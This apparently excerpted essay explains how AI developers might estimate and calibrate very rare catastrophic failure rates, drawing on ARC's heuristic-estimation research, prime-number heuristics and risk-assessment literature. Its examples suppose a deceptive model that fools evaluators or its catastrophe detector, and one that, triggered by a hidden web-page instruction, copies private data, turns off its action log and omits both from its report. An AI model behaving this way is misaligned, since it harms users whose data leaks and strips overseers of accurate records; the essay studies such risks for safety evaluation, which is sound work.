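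Nobody has yet made this work in an interesting case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose author does not speak for all of ARC, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC is a long way from training frontier models with these estimates.

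The advice may also be impossible to find by inspecting a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code shows nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a dangerous behaviour were hidden this well in a network's weights, no efficient analysis of the weights would find it. ARC therefore proposes watching training and recording structure as it forms. It conjectures that explaining a network this way should take about as much computation as training it.

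Training selects weights that make a model look good to the people who evaluate it, whereas nobody selected the primes to look random. A deceptive model might have parts that cause harm only in combination, and treating those parts as independent would then give a false estimate where accuracy matters most.

Most results also assume normally distributed inputs, but real users' requests do not follow a simple formula. ARC is willing to learn the distribution from samples because users' requests, unlike the weights, have not been optimised to fool anyone. For example, if the inputs are normal with a known variance, the estimator can learn the mean from samples and calculate the rest. Some dangerous inputs are impossible to sample, though. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A useful estimator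 would have to account for that input without being able to produce it.

Even a perfect estimate would give only the rate at which the detector C reports a catastrophe. A model more capable than C could produce catastrophic outputs that C marks as safe. ARC hopes to catch these with *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would flag an output that looks good for a different reason than usual. That requires a precise account of the usual reason, and nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

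## How to calibrate a failure-rate estimate

Even a good estimator of AI failure rates would sometimes miss a dependence, as heuristics in number theory do. A developer who gets an estimate of one failure in a trillion uses therefore needs to know how wrong such estimates tend to be. The number theory record suggests a procedure:

1. Test the estimator on failures common enough to measure by sampling, and record each error in powers of ten.
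2. Check whether the errors grow as the failures get rarer.
3. Search for causes that several parts of the estimate share, and compare the estimate with counts for subgroups of inputs.
4. Report chance error and structural error separately.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC illustrates the appeal of heuristic estimates with a catastrophe detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates takes about three million samples, whereas measuring the catastrophe rate directly would take about 10¹⁸.

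Now suppose the conditions are not quite independent. They might be that a model copies private data, turns off the log of its actions, and leaves both facts out of its report. Let one input in a billion contain something that triggers all three, such as a hidden instruction on a web page. This shared cause accounts for 10⁻⁹ of each condition's rate of 10⁻⁶, or 0.1% of it, so the single rates look almost the same as before. But the catastrophe rate is now

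$$10^{-9}+\left(10^{-6}-10^{-9}\right)^3\approx 10^{-9}.$$

The estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a billion. For a service with three billion requests a day, it implies one catastrophe in about 900,000 years, whereas the true rate implies three a day.

For twin primes, by contrast, all the known dependence raises the independent estimate by only about a third. Part of the reason is that primes are fairly common, and two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. Near a billion, one number in 21 is prime, so the independent estimate is one twin prime pair for about every 430 numbers, and dependence could raise this to at most one in 21. Dependence could change the estimate for the three conditions far more. Their true joint rate could be anything from 0 to 10⁻⁶, and the independent estimate is a trillion times below the top of that range.

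Measuring each condition's rate more precisely would not expose the shared cause. Detecting a 0.1% change in a rate at three standard deviations takes nine million occurrences of the condition, or nine trillion runs of the model if the condition occurs once in a million runs. Even then, the developers wouldn't know what the rate would have been without the shared cause.

A better method is to collect inputs that meet one condition and count how many also meet the other two. With the shared cause, one in a thousand does, compared with one in a trillion under independence. With the shared cause, 3,000 such inputs would therefore include about three that meet all the conditions. Random sampling would need three billion runs to find 3,000. A directed search might find them much sooner, but it could easily miss the inputs with the hidden instruction and find only the ordinary ways of meeting one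 condition.

### What a clean test shows

The first step of the procedure compares estimates with sampled rates, so we need to know which rates sampling can measure. If a failure has probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. So if n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

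A million tests without a failure put the rate below three in a million. At three billion requests a day, that limit still allows up to 9,000 failures a day. We would need three billion tests without a failure to lower it to one in a billion.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as later use. A million small variations on one prompt provide far less evidence than a million independent tests.

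A set of tests with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so we need to see some failures to check an estimate. If we see k of them, the measured rate has a relative error of about 1/√k, which is 32% for 10 failures and 10% for 100. With a million tests, we can measure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of about a third.

### Measuring the errors in powers of ten

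The error of an estimate, in powers of ten, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the measured rate. An error of −1 means the estimate is ten times too low, and for AI failures, underestimating is the dangerous error. The basic heuristic for twin primes below a billion has an error of −0.12, and the simplest guess for Mersenne primes has an error of about −1.05. For pairs of consecutive integers below a billion that are both prime, the basic heuristic has an error of +6.4.

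Ordinary absolute error is a poor measure here because it favors estimates of zero. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by 0.000001, while an estimate of five in a million is off by 0.000004. The second estimate is much more useful, and its error on the logarithmic scale is 0.7, while the error of the zero estimate is infinite.

The first recommendation in *Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010), a paper on how scientists estimate very unlikely disasters, is also to test predictions of smaller and more common events. But accuracy on common events doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare ones. Suppose each of six conditions holds for one input in ten, and they are independent except for a shared cause that makes all six hold for one input in 10,000. An estimate that assumes full independence would be within 1% of the true rate for any two conditions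 holding together, but about 100 times too low for all six.

| Conditions that must hold | Independent estimate | True rate | Error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01008 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00110 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00020 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | −1.04 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.00010 | −2.00 |

The error is negligible until the estimate that assumes independence falls to the probability of the shared cause. After that, it grows tenfold with each added condition. Someone who tested the estimator only on pairs of conditions would find it accurate to within 1%.

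Averaging the six errors would be a mistake because it hides their trend, which matters most when estimating a rate too low to measure. If the errors grow as failures get rarer, the developers should expect a larger error at the target rate than at any rate they have tested. If the errors stay flat, that is encouraging, but a rarer shared cause might still dominate at lower rates.

Tests with a known answer can extend calibration to rarer failures. A computer can run a small logical circuit with 30 input bits on all of its roughly one billion possible inputs, which gives a failure rate as exact as a count of primes. Developers can also train a network to misbehave when a particular combination of words appears. If they set the frequency of that combination to one in a billion, they know how often the trigger occurs without running a billion samples. These planted failures may be easier to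 estimate than the ones that arise naturally in training, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### Looking for shared causes

Christiano and colleagues give an example of how sorting test cases can lead to a missing dependence. They considered networks of n points joined by one-way links, each with a weight. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a route along the links that visits every point once and returns to the start, and its weight is the product of its links' weights. Computing the total weight of all such cycles is extremely hard, so they estimated it.

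The method picks n links at random, with heavier links more likely, and estimates the chance that they form a Hamiltonian cycle. In such a cycle, exactly one link leaves each point and exactly one arrives. The method estimates the chance that both conditions hold by presuming they are independent and multiplying their probabilities.

The resulting estimate did well on many kinds of network, but it did worse than a much cruder formula on networks where a few links were far heavier than the rest. This happened because the random selection often picked the same heavy link twice, and then neither requirement could hold. The corrected estimate treats the requirements as independent only among selections with no repeated link, which means dividing the product of their probabilities by the chance that no link repeats. For example, if that chance is 50% and each requirement holds 10% of the time,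 the original estimate is 1% and the corrected one is 2%. The corrected estimates were usually much better.

For a language model, the equivalent is to group test inputs by language, subject, length, or the tools the model can use, and compute a scaled residual for each group. Suppose an estimator gives a failure rate of one in 10,000 for every kind of input, and 100,000 tests produce the expected 10 failures. If all 10 occurred in the 10,000 tests where the model had web access, the estimate is too low for those tests and too high for the rest, since equal failure rates would produce this split only once in ten billion times. If half of all users later get web access, the overall failure rate will be five times as high.

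Among 100 subgroups, about five will be more than two standard deviations from the estimate by chance, even if the estimate is perfect. The developers should test any suspicious subgroup again on new inputs before they change the estimator.

Developers should also decide how to search for corrections before seeing whether each one raises or lowers the estimate. Christiano and colleagues show that an estimator can be badly wrong when someone selects the arguments it receives, even if every argument is valid. A developer who stops searching as soon as the estimate is low enough to allow a release is selecting arguments in this way.

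Ord and colleagues recommend dividing the assessors into a "blue" team that tries to be objective and a "red" team that argues for the danger. This helps to find arguments, but the final estimate may still be inaccurate. For example, a list of 300 unknown numbers might contain 100 that are 2 and 200 that are −1, so that they sum to 0. An estimator that knows these proportions counts each unrevealed number as 0 on average, so it starts with an estimate of 0. The two sides then take turns, one revealing a 2 and the other a −1. Each exchange adds 1, so after 100 exchanges the estimate is 100. Christiano and colleagues give an infinite version in which the estimate grows without limit although the true sum is finite.

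### The floor under a low estimate

An estimator's probabilities cover chance error but not the possibility that it has missed some structure. Let p be the estimated failure rate, q the probability that the estimator has missed something important, and r the failure rate in that case. The overall rate is then

$$(1-q)\,p+q\,r\;\ge\;q\,r.$$

If q = 1% and r = 10⁻⁴, the overall rate is at least 10⁻⁶, however small p is. Lowering p from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁸ would barely change it, so the developers would have to reduce q or r.

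Ord and colleagues make this argument with the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the estimate is too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when p is extremely small, almost any value of r is larger. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's number can be taken at face value, the probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

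Very low estimates can still be legitimate. Lotteries depend on probabilities well below one in a million, and they work because the organisers understand the draw and design it to have no hidden structure.

#### Estimating q

Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. By one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction.

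"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a flawed model. Its designers understood the underlying physics and the stakes were obvious, but they ignored the reactions of lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The Pentium flaw that Nicely found is an example of a flawed calculation.

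In an AI failure-rate estimate, the theory might wrongly assume that high-order correlations are negligible, the model might misdescribe the inputs, and the estimator's code might have a bug. If the theory and the model are each 99% likely to be adequate and the code is 99.9% likely to be correct, then q, the chance that at least one of the three is flawed, is 2.1%.

A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, put the chance of a disaster from exotic matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

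Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so we need to estimate r as well as q.

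The estimation method's own record is the best source for q, the probability of a structural error. By the rule of three, 300 independent tests with no structural error would put q below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Few methods have nearly that many independent tests, and tests where failures are common may miss errors that appear only where failures are rare.

A second argument can lower q. A 2008 study of whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider could be dangerous argued that they would decay at once. It then argued that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them easy to stop. It also argued that even stable, neutral black holes could not destroy the Earth quickly, because cosmic rays would have produced similar ones, and those would have destroyed dense stars that we can still see.

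If two estimators each have a 1% chance of missing something, and they fail independently, both miss it only once in 10,000 cases. With r = 10⁻⁴, the floor drops to 10⁻⁸. But two estimators that assume independence between the same parts of a network could easily miss the same link. Multiplying their values of q would repeat the mistake about the three conditions.

#### Reporting the two errors

Sampling can limit r to about 10⁻⁴ with 30,000 clean tests, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a million. With the lower limit, an estimator with q = 1% would bring the overall figure down to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times lower than sampling alone can establish. This is a real gain, though much smaller than an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ might suggest.

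Suppose the developers ran the model three million times without a catastrophe, saw each of ARC's three conditions about three times, and had a record that supports q = 1%. They could report the result as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, p | 10⁻¹⁸ | Product of the three measured rates |
| Chance error | A factor of about 3 either way | Only three occurrences of each condition |
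| Chance of missing structure, q | 1% | The estimator's record on other problems |
| Failure rate in that case, r | Up to 10⁻⁶ | No catastrophe in three million runs |
| Overall rate | Up to about 10⁻⁸ | p + qr |

The chance error in the second row is tiny compared with the gap between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁸. A developer who reported only the first two rows would greatly understate the uncertainty.

The developers can also check whether the stated chance error is accurate. If an estimator gives ranges that should contain the true rate 90% of the time, about 18 of 20 ranges should contain it. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow, since a well-calibrated estimator would do that badly in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20.

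### Does the comparison with primes hold?

Number theory offers some grounds for optimism, because its heuristics can take in corrections one at a time and the corrections are often modest. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Their first estimate is 2.8%. It falls to 2.3% when they check the cases with a = 6, and then to 1.4% when they account for solutions that are multiples of smaller ones. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and considering remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. Checking more small cases reduces it to about 0.01%, consistent with Fermat's proof that there are no solutions.

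Heuristics have also been right where Euler was wrong. He conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

However, the same method fails for a³ + b³ = c³. It predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1, including about three with a and b up to a million, but there are none. A computer search up to a million gives only weak evidence against the heuristic, because finding no solutions when we expect three has a probability of 5%. The heuristic fails because it ignores a fixed formula that would produce every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Someone who had seen the method succeed on fourth powers would have had little reason to expect this failure.

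Neural networks are also harder to deal with than equations in three important ways.

Training favours weights that make a model look safe to its evaluators, so hidden shared causes may be more common in networks than we would expect from a comparison with primes.

Unlike the primes, a model's inputs change after release. Suppose a prompt that triggers all three of ARC's conditions makes up one input in a billion during testing. If someone posts the prompt online and it becomes one input in a million, the catastrophe rate rises a thousandfold with no change to the model. An estimator that analyses only the weights can't predict this increase. It can predict what happens for each kind of input, but developers must then track how common each kind becomes.

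Finally, we have no exact counts of large models' failures like those we have for twin primes. A company that has seen 10 failures knows the rate only to within a third, and its detector may have misjudged some outputs. With so few failures, the company could not tell a structural error of 30%, like the one for twin primes, from chance.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but holds that a more sophisticated argument would then explain why. The Hamiltonian cycle estimate and the equation with cubes both fit this description. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found good heuristic explanations for most of the patterns they have studied closely. They expect that a thorough investigation of an unexplained pattern would usually explain it within months or years. They also doubt that mathematicians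 have forgotten the exceptions, because a pattern with no explanation would be famous.

If they are right, it is worth investigating every discrepancy found in testing, because there is probably a reason that the developers can add to the estimator. But somebody has to notice the discrepancy first. Artin's mistake went unnoticed for 30 years until the Lehmers counted enough primes, and a shared cause that affects one input in a billion may go unnoticed until the model is in use. Finding the explanation can take a long time too. Chebyshev noticed the bias named after him in 1853, and Christiano and colleagues think many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic reason.

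A developer who must decide on a release within weeks cannot count on someone explaining a discrepancy in time. The discrepancy should raise q until someone finds the reason for it, adds that reason to the estimator, and tests the new version on fresh cases.
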